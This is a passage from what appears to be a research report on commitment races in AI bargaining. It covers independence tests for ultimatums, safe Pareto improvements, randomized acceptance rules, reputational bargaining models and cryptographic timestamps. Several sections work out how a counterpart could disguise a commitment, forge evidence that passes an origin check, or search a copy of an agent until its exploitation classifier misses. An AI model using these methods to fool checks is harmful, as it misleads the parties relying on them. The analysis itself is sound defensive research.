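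The same is true for each of the other 69. Each of the 70 could conclude that Bob's demand doesn't depend on them, although he makes it only because so many of them yield. He would drop the demand only if at least fifteen of them switched together, since with 55 yielding he would earn $4.95.

The formal definition handles this better than the informal test. It counts Alice's policy as relevant if changing it would make a difference for some values of the other variables, even if those are not the actual values. If exactly 55 of the other 99 agents yielded, Alice's choice would determine whether $9 was worth demanding, so Bob's commitment is responsive to her. But if the actual number is 70, Alice may not care, because her refusal deters nobody unless others refuse too, as with the boulders.

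### When the rule is part of the policy

Alice's policy may be to decide whether to yield based on whether Bob's commitment is independent, and Bob may know this. The definition of independence could then become circular, because whether his commitment is independent depends on what he would do if she yielded or refused. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* allows this kind of circular dependence, but a model that contains it may have several solutions or none.

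Suppose Alice can see Bob's entire rule, including what he would demand from someone who always refuses. If he would demand $9 from people who yield and $5 from people who always refuse, she refuses the $9 and he gets $5. If he would demand $9 from everyone, his commitment passes her test for independence and he gets $9. Bob therefore prefers to demand $9 from everyone. Doing so would cost him $5 against someone who always refused, but Alice isn't such a person.

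Alice can know everything about how Bob now behaves and still wrongly conclude that he committed himself independently of her policy. She has to ask whether he would have committed himself if she had always been known to refuse everyone, and he would not have. This test also removes the circularity, because a policy of refusing everyone can be described without mentioning independence.

Kenton and colleagues run into a similar problem with thermostats. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same goes for many AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer adapts once training ends and it is frozen,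 but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

An AI that always demands $9 can be unresponsive to Alice's policy when considered alone, but responsive when its training is included. If its developers trained it to make that demand because they expected agents like Alice to yield, Alice should apply the test to the developers. To do so, she must know much more than what the AI would do now, and the definition does not specify how far back she should go.

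### Participation and foreknowledge independence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda contains two definitions that differ in the same way as the two versions of the test. They come from work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the formal idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, with a story about two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. They fear a war if both insist on it. One possible improvement would be for each country to demand exactly what it would have demanded anyway, but for both to accept the result of a simulated war if they can't agree. DiGiovanni calls this simulated conflict in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The countries would avoid the destruction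 of a real war without first having to settle what a fair division is.

The difficulty is that a country might demand more once it knows that the war will only be simulated. Its counterpart will then be reluctant to take part. DiGiovanni offers two ways of stating that taking part does not encourage higher demands:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not participated.
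- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not participate.

An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but only because it expected the counterpart to participate when it chose that figure. If it had known the counterpart would not participate, it would have demanded 50%.

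The formal versions treat each agent's way of bargaining as a program. Let p be the list of programs that the agents start with, and let f be the change to them, so that f(p) is the list of changed programs. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some set of possible lists, no agent does worse under f(p) than under p. Write pᵢ for agent i's original program, f(p)ᵢ for its changed one, and d(q) for the demands that a program q makes. Two more programs are needed:

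- aᵢ is the program that i would have chosen if every other agent j had used pⱼ instead of f(p)ⱼ.
- bᵢ is the program that i would have chosen if i had believed that every other agent j would use pⱼ instead of f(p)ⱼ.

DiGiovanni calls f and p together "demand-preserving" if d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ) for every agent, meaning that the change does not alter anyone's demands. They are participation-independent if they are demand-preserving and pᵢ = aᵢ for every agent, and foreknowledge-independent if they are demand-preserving and pᵢ = bᵢ for every agent. DiGiovanni may revise these working definitions, and according to the agenda, the notion of a program's "demands" is not fully precise.

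The same distinction applies to commitments, with "yields" in place of "participates". Suppose Bob cannot see Alice's policy, guesses that she will yield, and commits to demanding $9. He would have done the same if she had been a refuser, so his commitment is participation-independent, like the 60% demand. But he would have asked for $5 if he had known that she would refuse, so his commitment is not foreknowledge-independent.

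The same applies when agents choose their programs without seeing each other's choices. In that case, pᵢ = aᵢ holds automatically, because no agent can respond to a choice it cannot see. A test based on Alice's actual policy therefore classifies every blind commitment as independent, even if Bob chose his strategically. Under a test that changes Bob's belief about Alice's policy instead, his strategic commitment fails, but so does that of anyone who responded to an honest mistake about her.

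DiGiovanni's simple argument for participation independence is that a counterpart who agrees to the arrangement is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that the AI makes the same demands as if it could not rely on the arrangement, so it will not cause extra conflict with counterparts who stay out.

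Whether Alice can apply the independence rule using her actual policy depends on what she hopes to achieve by refusing. Her actual policy is enough if she only wants to deter counterparts who can observe her. If she also wants to discourage people from choosing not to observe her and committing in the hope that it works out, she needs to know what they believed about her policy.

### What a counterpart would have done

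Both definitions depend on what would have happened, which somebody has to check. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study players who submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program and can secure at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

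According to the agenda, these results assume verifiable counterfactuals, meaning that each agent can establish precisely how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise, an agent might worry that its counterpart will exploit its offer to renegotiate by demanding more.

A program's code can in principle show how that program responds to different inputs. But aᵢ and bᵢ are programs the agent would have submitted instead, and the submitted program may contain no trace of them. For example, Bob could submit a program that always demands $9, having chosen it over an even split because he expected Alice to yield. Reading the code would show Alice only that the program always demands $9. This problem with participation independence doesn't affect the 2024 results, because they also assume that agents choose their programs independently of each other.

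DiGiovanni hopes to relax both assumptions. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold if agents commit at different times, although one could then influence the other by announcing its commitment first. The agenda also raises the more speculative possibility that advanced AIs could make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory that produced the other side's commitment, which would let them apply the independence rule directly.

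Agents might also respond to much cruder information than a full policy. A counterpart could bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, regardless of how they use them. If Bob demands $9 from every agent with a reputation for flexibility, his demand to Alice depends on her reputation and not on the details of her policy. A test of whether his commitment was independent of her policy therefore has to imagine a refusal by Alice that Bob would have noticed.

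### Keeping a commitment after learning about the other side

So far Bob's commitment has been irrevocable. Suppose instead that he committed to $9 in January, before he had heard of Alice, but kept the right to withdraw. In March he learns that she yields to independent commitments, and he does not withdraw.

Bob's decision in January was independent of Alice's policy. But in March he could still have switched to $5, and he would have if her policy had been to refuse $9, since $9 would then have got him nothing. Keeping the commitment was therefore a new choice that depended on her policy. To find out whether a revocable commitment is responsive, Alice should look at the last moment when Bob could have withdrawn it, because even an accurate record of when he signed won't show whether he kept it because of her policy.

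A commitment may also be only partly independent. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows agents to constrain their later choices early and decide the rest after learning more. If Bob resolved in January never to accept less than $5 and decided on $9 in March, after reading Alice's code, only the $5 minimum is independent.

Updateless agents complicate matters because they don't normally change their policies when they receive information. If Bob considered the possibility of refusers when he chose his policy in January, learning in March which kind Alice is will not make him reconsider. But if it never occurred to him that anyone would refuse, he could either keep his original policy or ask which policy he should have chosen in January had he thought of refusers.

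Suppose he does the latter, and decides that he should have put the share of refusers at r. Demanding $9 would have been worth 9(1 − r) dollars on average, so he keeps the commitment if r is below 4/9 and otherwise switches to $5. This new decision depends on his beliefs about agents in general, but not on Alice's own policy, unless she made him think of refusers. His commitment would therefore pass the test that changes her policy, but could fail the one that changes his belief.

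An agent that is willing to reconsider in this way can be exploited. Imagine a driver in a game of Chicken who plans never to swerve, because she expects other drivers to predict this and swerve themselves. It hasn't occurred to her that some drivers never swerve for anyone. If another driver keeps coming, she thinks of this possibility and reconsiders. Suppose she loses 10 points in a crash and 1 point by swerving. She should have planned to swerve if more than one driver in ten never swerves. But a driver who would otherwise swerve can predict this reasoning and keep coming to prompt it. In some situations, no policy is both the best one given the new possibility and safe from this manipulation.

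Alice could protect herself by never reconsidering, and the independence rule gives her counterparts another reason to do the same. If she treats revocable commitments as new choices but yields to irrevocable ones, then Bob, who wants her $9, does better to bind himself irrevocably before he learns anything about her. Such haste is what makes commitment races dangerous. To avoid rewarding it, Alice would have to find out whether Bob gave up the right to withdraw because he expected agents like her to be lenient.

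## Game-theoretic models of disguised commitments

Alice could also respond to a demand for $9 in a way that leaves Bob no better off than a demand for $5 would. If she can do this, she does not need to know whether his commitment is disguised.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair demands at random, with a probability that depends on their size. Suppose Alice thinks $5 is fair. If Bob demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9 (about 55.6%), so the demand earns him slightly less than $5 on average. In general, she accepts an unfair demand of d dollars with a probability just under 5/d. This policy is origin-blind, meaning that it depends on what is demanded and not on how the demand arose. Bob gains nothing by committing early, sending a clerk or making himself unable to change his demand, because none of these changes the probability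 that Alice accepts.

Other rules also discourage unfair demands, but they reject more offers. If Alice accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share it gave her, Bob would still do best by offering her half, but she would take an offer of $1 only 10% of the time. The 5/d rule is the most lenient one that doesn't reward demands above $5. It also lets agents with different ideas of fairness agree most of the time. If Bob sincerely believes that he deserves $6, Alice will still accept five times out of six.

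Mikhail Samin has extended the rule to threats in general. In a game of Chicken where the fair outcome is worth 2 points to each driver, winning is worth 5, and a crash loses each driver 100 points, Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time against an opponent who has committed to driving straight. The opponent then averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85 points, which is less than the fair outcome. A crash is so bad for the opponent that a small risk of one is enough to remove the gain from committing. An agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs to calculate that risk, and Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them to refuse.

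Refusals also have to be final. Suppose Bob knows that Alice will settle for $5 if she refuses his first demand. He can then open with $9, which she accepts with probability 5/9, and earn an average of 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or $7.22. To deter him, she would have to refuse every opening demand for $9. Alternatively, she could refuse to reopen talks, but a counterpart may return with a better offer for honest reasons, for example because its alternative turned out worse than it expected. Alice would want to know whether the new offer came from new information or was planned from the start, and the policy was supposed to avoid that kind of question.

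The policy costs Alice money when the ultimatum is independent. If Bob's board fixed his $9 demand years ago, her refusals deter nobody, and both sides get nothing four times in nine. She earns 56 cents on average instead of $1. In the earlier example, where one in five counterparts had independently committed to $9, she would average $4.11, compared with $4 for never yielding and $4.20 for an independence rule that never makes mistakes.

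Under Alice's policy, an agent that always demands $9 earns slightly less than $5 from her, so designers who copy the most successful agents have no reason to copy it.

The responder must commit to the lottery in advance, since an agent that simply best-responds would always accept. An updateless agent could keep refusing at the planned rate, but nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky has said that the rule describes properties a solution should have and does not come from first principles.

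### What an origin check adds

Alice can combine the lottery with an origin check, even an unreliable one. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose an independent ultimatum passes the check with probability a, and a disguised one passes with probability b. Alice accepts with probability q after a pass and r after a fail. A disguised demand for $9 then earns 9[bq + (1 − b)r] dollars on average, so to deter it she needs

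9[bq + (1 − b)r] ≤ 5.

She accepts independent ultimatums with probability aq + (1 − a)r and wants to maximize this probability. If the check is informative, a is greater than b, so accepting more often after a pass mostly benefits independent counterparts. She should therefore raise q as far as the condition allows, and raise r only once q has reached 1.

If a check passes 95% of independent ultimatums and 10% of disguised ones, Alice can accept every demand for $9 that passes and about 51% of those that fail. The table compares this case with having no check and with having a poor check that passes 80% of disguised ultimatums.

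| Disguises that pass | $9 demands accepted after a pass | $9 demands accepted after a fail | Independent $9 demands accepted | Independent $6 demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 50.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 0% | 66.0% | 95.8% |

Alice accepts half the demands that fail a good check. She can be this lenient if nine disguises in ten fail, because she only has to keep the average payoff of a disguise at $5 or below. If she refused every demand that failed, she would still accept 95% of independent ultimatums.

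Even a weak check can let the recipient accept every demand that passes it. She has to refuse some of them only if more than 5/9 of disguised demands get through. For demands of $6 the threshold is 5/6, so even the poor check lets her accept nearly all the independent demands.

Most of the benefit of the good check goes to the counterpart. An independently committed Bob earns $8.78 on average instead of $5, while Alice gains only 42 cents. A board with a real budget limit therefore has more reason than Alice to pay for the check or keep the necessary records. But the check also lets stubborn agents do well again. If designers copy whatever earns most, a policy that pays independent ultimatums $8.78 will lead to more of them. The plain lottery avoids this problem.

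The calculation depends on four assumptions about the counterpart:

- **It knows Alice's policy.** If Bob believes that she accepts 70% of demands for $9, he expects $6.30 and isn't deterred, whatever she really does.
- **It cares only about its average payoff.** If Bob valued money at its square root, she could accept up to 74.5% of disguised demands, because he would dislike the risk of getting nothing.
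- **Disguise is free.** If it cost Bob $1, she could accept two-thirds of them.
- **It would otherwise get $5.** If Bob could get only $3 by negotiating honestly, she would have to accept no more than a third.

The last assumption is the most worrying, since the counterparts with the poorest alternatives are the hardest to deter.

### Repeated attempts at disguise

A counterpart may be able to try more than once. Suppose Bob has already bound himself to $9 and is preparing false evidence that his commitment was independent. He can run the check himself and show Alice only a version that passes. If each attempt has a separate 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, which is just over 5/9. If Alice accepts everything that passes, Bob earns $5.13 on average even if she refuses everything that fails, so her policy of always accepting after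 a pass no longer deters him.

At first she can fix this with little loss by accepting 97.5% of the demands that pass, which lets through about 93% of independent ultimatums. But if Bob has sixteen attempts, 81% of disguises pass and she can accept only about 65% of independent ultimatums. With thirty attempts, disguises pass slightly more often than genuine evidence does, and the check is practically useless. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Repetition helps Bob less if every version has the same flaw, and more if he learns from each failure.

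Alice is much worse off if Bob can run the check before he binds himself. He prepares one disguise, demands $9 if it passes, and otherwise asks for $5. With a 10% chance of passing, this earns him 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5, or $5.40 on average. He no longer risks anything by trying, so Alice can't deter him by refusing demands that fail the check. She has to lower her acceptance rate after a pass to 5/9, and the check then gains her nothing.

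Whether a counterpart can rehearse the check matters as much as how accurate the check is. Alice could publish how often disguises pass without revealing how the check works. She could also charge for each attempt. Bob gets $9 if his disguise passes and $5 otherwise, so an attempt with a 10% chance of passing is worth 40 cents to him. If an attempt costs more than that, he won't try, and Alice can safely accept everything that passes.

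### Waiting to see who gives way

Alice has so far had to decide immediately, but in many negotiations she could wait to see whether Bob backs down. Economists study this in models of reputational bargaining, where some players cannot accept less than they have demanded and flexible players imitate them. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys these models.

Suppose there is a small chance that Bob is committed to demanding $9, while everyone knows that Alice is flexible. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1991 that if both are patient and can make offers frequently, Bob gets close to $9 almost immediately, however small that chance is.

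Fanning and Wolitzky explain why Alice would soon give in if Bob didn't back down. She will turn him down today only if she thinks he may soon drop the act. Each time he doesn't, she becomes more confident that he is bound, so there must be some date by which she would give in. Shortly before that date, holding out is worthwhile only if Bob is very likely to back down in the little time left. If he doesn't, the same argument applies to the even shorter time that remains, and so on. But the chance that he is flexible is too small to allow for all these expected retreats, so the date can't be far away.

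In this model, almost everyone Alice yields to is pretending. She knows this but still yields, because she best-responds to the odds at every moment and has no policy of refusing.

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), either player may be bound to a fixed demand. If their demands are incompatible, each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first, while delay makes the money they are dividing worth less to both. A player who is not bound concedes at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

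Suppose Alice demands $5, Bob demands $9, and a day's delay costs each of them 1% of what they eventually get. Each has a 1% chance of being bound to their demand.

- Alice could concede now and get $1, so another day's wait costs her 1 cent. If Bob concedes she gets $5, a gain of $4. She is indifferent if he concedes at a rate of 0.25% a day.
- Bob could concede now and get $5, so waiting costs him 5 cents a day. If Alice concedes he also gains $4. He is indifferent if she concedes at a rate of 1.25% a day.

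In general, if the players demand d₁ and d₂ and the daily cost of delay is r, player 1 concedes at the rate r(10 − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂ − 10).

The longer a player holds out, the more likely that player is to be bound. This probability grows at the player's own rate of concession, so Alice's grows five times as fast as Bob's. Starting from 1%, hers would reach 100% after about 368 days, and his after more than 1,800. But a flexible Bob would concede as soon as he was sure that Alice was bound, and a flexible Alice would not concede just before that. Abreu and Gul prove that both probabilities must reach 100% at the same moment. For Bob's to reach 100% when Alice's does, he must concede at the very start with a probability of 97.5%. If he doesn't concede then, the probability that he is bound jumps from 1% to about 40%, and the wait can last up to about a year.

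The greedier demand is therefore the weaker disguise. Someone who demands $9 leaves the other side so little that it loses almost nothing by waiting. The person making the demand therefore has to concede slowly to keep the other side waiting. Alice averages $4.90 in this example, even though she can't check where Bob's demand came from. The small chance that she can't give way either protects her from Myerson's result.

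Even a Bob who is truly bound to $9 has to wait before Alice yields, and the delay reduces the value of his $9 to almost exactly $5. This is because a flexible Bob who has held out is indifferent between waiting for the $9 and conceding immediately for $5. The delay also reduces the value of Alice's $1 to about 56 cents. Yudkowsky's lottery produces the same amounts, with refusal as the penalty instead of delay. The lottery only works if Alice binds herself to it, whereas in this model she never has to act against her interests at the time.

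But this protection weakens if binding oneself is easy. The imitators in the model are flexible, so Alice can outlast them, but a disguised commitment may be completely irrevocable, with only its origin misrepresented. If more than about 40% of those who demand $9 are truly bound, for whatever reason, Alice concedes to some of them immediately, and demanding $9 becomes worth more than $5. Among AI systems that can alter their own code, the share might well be that high, and Alice would then have to ask why they had bound themselves.

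The delay can also be very wasteful. If Alice and Bob both demand $9 and are otherwise alike, each can expect only $1, and waiting destroys the other $8. This happens even though they will almost certainly agree in the end, since the chance that both are bound is only one in 10,000.

### When truly stubborn players are rare

Players can usually choose among several demands, and a disguise becomes less convincing as more players use it. If 1% of players are bound to demand $9 and half of the flexible players copy them, only about 2% of those who demand $9 are bound. This is also why players are suspicious of concealed rocks. Flexible players spread out across different demands until no disguise pays better than another.

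Abreu and Gul show that as bound players become very rare on both sides, the delay disappears and the players divide the money according to their patience, provided a wide enough range of demands is available. Equally patient players get about $5 each. If delay costs Alice twice as much as it costs Bob, she gets $3.33. In the example above, if the chance that each player is bound falls from 1% to 0.01%, the probability that Bob concedes immediately rises from 97.5% to 99.9%. Without this immediate concession, the contest would last so long that the player whose reputation grows faster would almost certainly win.

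The result barely depends on who makes offers when, provided both sides can make them frequently. There is therefore little to gain from moving first, which is encouraging for anyone worried about commitment races. But the result assumes that both sides know the odds and each other's patience, and that neither can bind itself during the bargaining.

In a variant by Shinsuke Kambe, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, players are flexible when they name their demands and then have some chance of becoming attached to them. They choose demands that add up to exactly the total, so they agree immediately. The player who is more likely to become attached receives more. If both players are equally patient, and Bob has a 10% chance of becoming attached while Alice has a 1% chance, Bob gets $6.67. An attached Bob would truthfully tell Alice that he can't go lower, but he would have chosen his figure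 with her in mind, so his commitment is responsive.

Having another deal available can remove the incentive to pretend to be committed. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied players who can leave for such a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are splitting $10, each could get $2 elsewhere, and the only stubborn players on either side demand $9. If Bob convinces Alice that he is bound to $9, she leaves, because $2 is better than $1. He therefore has no reason to convince her, and they immediately agree on the split they would have reached without any stubborn players. The incentive returns if some stubborn players demand $7, because the $3 they leave Alice is better than her alternative.

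Fanning and Wolitzky also discuss players who misdescribe their own commitments. Such a player may claim to be permanently bound and act that way for a long time, but eventually accept any offer. If these players are more common than those who never yield, it makes sense for an opponent to keep waiting, and even a truthful claim to be bound becomes much less effective.

A mediator can sometimes speed up agreement by asking each side privately whether it would accept a particular deal and announcing the deal only if both say yes. This helps only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have agreed. Mediation saves more time for two flexible players than for a flexible player facing someone who claims to be bound, which gives flexible players a reason to answer honestly.

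These models take the bound players as given. In an evolutionary model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, the sophistication needed to adapt slightly lowers a player's payoff, so simple stubborn types never die out. Whenever a type that demands $9 survives, a type that demands $1 must survive too. If this is right, an agent can expect to keep meeting some ultimatums made independently of its policy, however well it deters the rest.

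### Proving a demand to a third party

Bob may be able to prove his case to a third party. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) adds a court, an arbitrator or a war to Abreu and Gul's model. Only the player making a demand knows whether it is justified, and a player with a justified demand never accepts less. If the dispute goes to external resolution, a justified player wins against an unjustified one. For the independence rule, the third party could be an auditor who establishes whether a commitment was independent.

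*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details for the case where only one side, say Bob, can start proceedings. If Bob is justified, he gets opportunities to issue an ultimatum at random times, for instance when he finds evidence or a lawyer, and he always takes them. If he isn't, he can bluff with the same ultimatum at any time. Alice then either yields or lets the case go ahead.

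Suppose again that Bob demands $9 and Alice demands $5, so that $4 is in dispute. Issuing the ultimatum costs Bob $1.20. Fighting the case costs Alice 80 cents, and she wins the disputed $4 if he is bluffing, so fighting is worthwhile if the chance that he is bluffing is above 20%. If that chance were always below 20%, she would yield every time, and he would bluff more. In equilibrium, one ultimatum in five is therefore a bluff, as long as Bob is willing to bluff at all. He stops bluffing once the chance that Alice is justified exceeds 70%, because he is then too likely to lose.

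The possibility of proof also changes how Alice interprets silence. If a justified Bob would issue an ultimatum at the first opportunity, each day without one is some evidence that he is not justified. But if Bob's reputation is already so strong that a bluffer would issue ultimatums more often than a justified player, silence is some evidence that he is justified. An unjustified Bob can therefore gain from the court's existence, but only if his initial reputation is neither very low nor very high.

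When justified players are rare on both sides, the court never helps an unjustified Bob and often hurts him. Let r be each side's daily cost of delay and γ the rate at which a justified player gets opportunities to go to court. If a wide range of demands is available, Ekmekci and Zhang find that Bob's share approaches

r/(max{r, γ} + r).

With r at 1% a day, he gets $5 if opportunities arise no more than once in 100 days on average. If they arise once in 25 days, he gets only $2. Neither the cost of the proceedings nor the court's treatment of two unjustified players affects this limit.

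This suggests that Alice could benefit from an origin check that counterparts rarely use. If independent counterparts could easily prove their independence, those who offered no proof would look suspicious. However, the model assumes that every justified player eventually gets a chance to prove that they are justified and always takes it. A natural rock can't apply to an auditor, and a board that fixed its budget years ago may have kept no record of why. If Alice treated their lack of proof as evidence of disguise, she would refuse ultimatums that she should accept under the independence rule.

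The model also takes for granted that the auditor can tell the difference. In the main version, an unjustified Bob never beats a justified Alice, and only his chances against an unjustified Alice vary. If both sides can issue ultimatums frequently, the outcome may be inefficient even when justified players are rare.

### A classifier for exploitation

Kokotajlo has proposed building a check for exploitation into the agent. The agent pursues its goals as usual, but a classifier checks whether each situation the agent imagines would amount to being exploited. The agent avoids any action that triggers the classifier strongly enough. Alternatively, it could treat being exploited as an extremely bad outcome, which might be equivalent.

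As Kokotajlo acknowledges, this approach depends on how good the classifier is compared with the adversaries it will face. It might miss exploitation, or it might wrongly flag good deals and lead the agent to turn them down. By the earlier calculation, missed cases are the more serious problem. A classifier that wrongly flagged half of independent ultimatums but missed only 10% of disguised ones would still let Alice accept about 75% of the independent ones if she combined it with the lottery.

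But adversaries will look for cases the classifier misses. If Bob has a copy of Alice, he can try demands and stories on it until one fools the classifier. Suppose he has already bound himself to $9, and each attempt has a separate 1% chance of success. After 81 attempts, his chance of having succeeded exceeds 5/9. With a miss rate of one in a million, he would need about 811,000 attempts, which might take a fast computer very little time. If he can search before binding himself, he profits from even a small chance of success, as long as the search takes little enough computation.

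Kokotajlo answers that the classifier can count the search itself as exploitation. If Alice knows that Bob used a simulation of her and a lot of computing power to find a demand she wouldn't object to, she can object to it for that reason. She would then be vulnerable only to counterparts who had simulated her without her knowledge. Kokotajlo thinks an agent facing adversaries far more intelligent than itself is probably in serious trouble anyway.

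This is a sensible addition, but it requires the classifier to check a demand's origin. Alice now has to judge how Bob found his demand as well as how much worse off it would leave her, and the demand itself may not show that he searched for it.

Kokotajlo also suggests that a more advanced agent could revise its classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, much as courts reinterpret a constitution. The agent would apply the existing classifier to that reasoning, to prevent anyone from exploiting it through the revisions. Revising the classifier would help against forms of exploitation that the designers didn't foresee, but an adversary who can predict the agent's reasoning could search for arguments that lead to a favorable revision, as well as for demands that the classifier accepts.

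One critic objects that adversaries may not adapt, because they can use the same reasoning to adopt rigid constraints of their own. Kokotajlo replies that an agent that refuses such adversaries hasn't been exploited, because they don't benefit, but agrees that they could still harm it greatly and that, if there are enough of them, resisting exploitation may not be worth it. The critic would rather leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs and focus on failsafes, such as safe Pareto improvements, that limit the damage when two rigid policies meet.

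## What timestamps and attested computation can prove

To judge where Bob's commitment came from, Alice, an auditor or a classifier needs evidence that Bob can't easily forge. Cryptographers have known since about 1990 how to prove that a text existed by a certain date. Newer hardware can prove which program made a decision and what information it was given, which might show that the program had no information about Alice.

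### Sealing and dating a text

Suppose Bob decides in January to demand $9 and wants to be able to prove this in March, but doesn't want to tell anyone yet. He can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, its hash. Hashes are easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same one. Bob does the following:

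1. He writes "I will demand $9" and adds a long random number, which cryptographers call a salt.
2. He computes the hash of the text and salt together and sends it to Alice.
3. In March, he shows her the text and the salt. She computes the hash herself and checks that it matches.

Without the salt, Alice could hash every demand Bob might make and see which one matched. "Seal" is a better word for the hash here than "commitment", the cryptographers' term, because the hash ties Bob only to a text, and he can still demand whatever he likes.

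Alice knows the date because she received the seal in January. Bob needs a witness to convince people he hadn't met by then. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service to which clients send only the hashes of their documents. The service returns each hash with the date and its digital signature, so it learns nothing about the documents and doesn't have to store them. The paper's initial version of the service keeps a dated copy of every document, so it could read everything and would need a lot of storage.

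*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) made this an internet standard. A timestamp authority must use a reliable clock and a signing key used only for timestamps. It must not examine the hash, except to check its length, and its certificates don't name the requester. Anyone who steals the key can backdate certificates, so nobody can then trust any certificate signed with it, although the authority's records may help to tell real ones from false ones. Bob can protect himself by getting certificates from two authorities.

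A corrupt authority could still sell him a false date. Haber and Stornetta prevent this by linking the certificates. Certificate number n contains the client's hash yₙ, the time tₙ, the client's identity IDₙ and the link

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)),

where H is a hash function. Each certificate therefore includes the previous client's request and a hash of the link before it. The service also tells each client who came next. Suppose that in March it tries to sell Bob a certificate for 10 January. The next certificate from that day would have to contain his hash, but another client already holds it, and it doesn't. Anyone who doubts Bob can ask that client, then the one after. The service can cheat only by inventing enough clients to outlast the most suspicious challenger.

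Their other scheme needs no central service. A fixed but random-looking calculation on Bob's hash picks the k other users who must date and sign it. If a fraction ε of users are dishonest, he has to try (1/ε)ᵏ hashes on average before he gets only dishonest witnesses. With one user in ten dishonest and ten witnesses, that is ten billion hashes. Bob can change the salt as often as he likes without changing the text, so he avoids a further obstacle that Haber and Stornetta mention, which is that a cheat must also find a plausible document to match the hash. The scheme therefore needs enough witnesses to make the search itself impractical.

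Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, make the record easier to publicise. They combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which they suggest printing in a newspaper. If a million people take part, each participant needs to keep only 20 other hashes to connect their own to the printed one. Many libraries will hold copies of the newspaper, so nobody can easily alter the printed hash.

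A public ledger can replace the newspaper. The Bitcoin developer Todd built OpenTimestamps, which combines any number of hashes into one and records it in Bitcoin, a payment ledger that no single party controls. Each block of Bitcoin transactions has a timestamp, which Todd considers very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

All these methods prove that a text existed no later than a given time. They differ in what Alice has to trust and in how precise the time is.

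| Method | What Alice relies on | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Seal sent to Alice | Her own records | When she received it |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's honesty and the security of its key | The accuracy of its clock |
| Linked certificates | Other clients being real and keeping their certificates | Between the previous request and the next |
| Public ledger | No group being able to rewrite the ledger | Probably two or three hours |

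Timestamp precision matters if the counterpart is an AI that could read Alice's code and bind itself within minutes. If she published her code at noon, an imprecise ledger time of 11 a.m. doesn't show that Bob hadn't read it before committing.

Old seals can also lose their value when researchers learn to find two texts with the same hash. This is a particular problem for the independence rule, which gives Bob a reason to rely on very old commitments. Bayer and colleagues advise using a better hash function to timestamp the document and its old certificate together before the old function fails. Renewing the certificate alone, as Haber and Stornetta originally suggested, doesn't work because someone who can find matching texts could later swap the document.

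### Proving that a text is recent

Bob can prove that he wrote a text no earlier than a certain time by including something nobody could have known before then. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper. A long random number is better than a headline because nobody can guess it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public source of random numbers. Its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a service that publishes a signed, dated 512-bit random string at regular intervals, such as once a minute, and links each entry to the one before. If Bob's text contains the string for noon on 3 March, he finished it after noon. If he also gets a timestamp for 12:05, he must have finished it between noon and 12:05.

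The operator of such a service might know the numbers in advance. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, address this by measuring pairs of entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart. Nobody could have known the results beforehand, assuming, among other things, that no signal travels faster than light. Separate organisations take the measurements, process them and supply an extra random input, and they record each step in interlinked chains of hashes, so none of them can control the result or change it later without being detected. The service produced a random string in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts.

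Alice will rarely want proof that Bob's commitment is recent, since an old one is better evidence of independence. The random string also shows only that the text is recent, and Bob can copy an old decision into a new document. Such strings are more useful for showing that Bob couldn't have run a computation in advance, if the computation depends on the string.

### Misleading with a true date

Timestamps would stop Bob from backdating his commitment, as some companies did with stock options, but he can still mislead Alice with correct dates.

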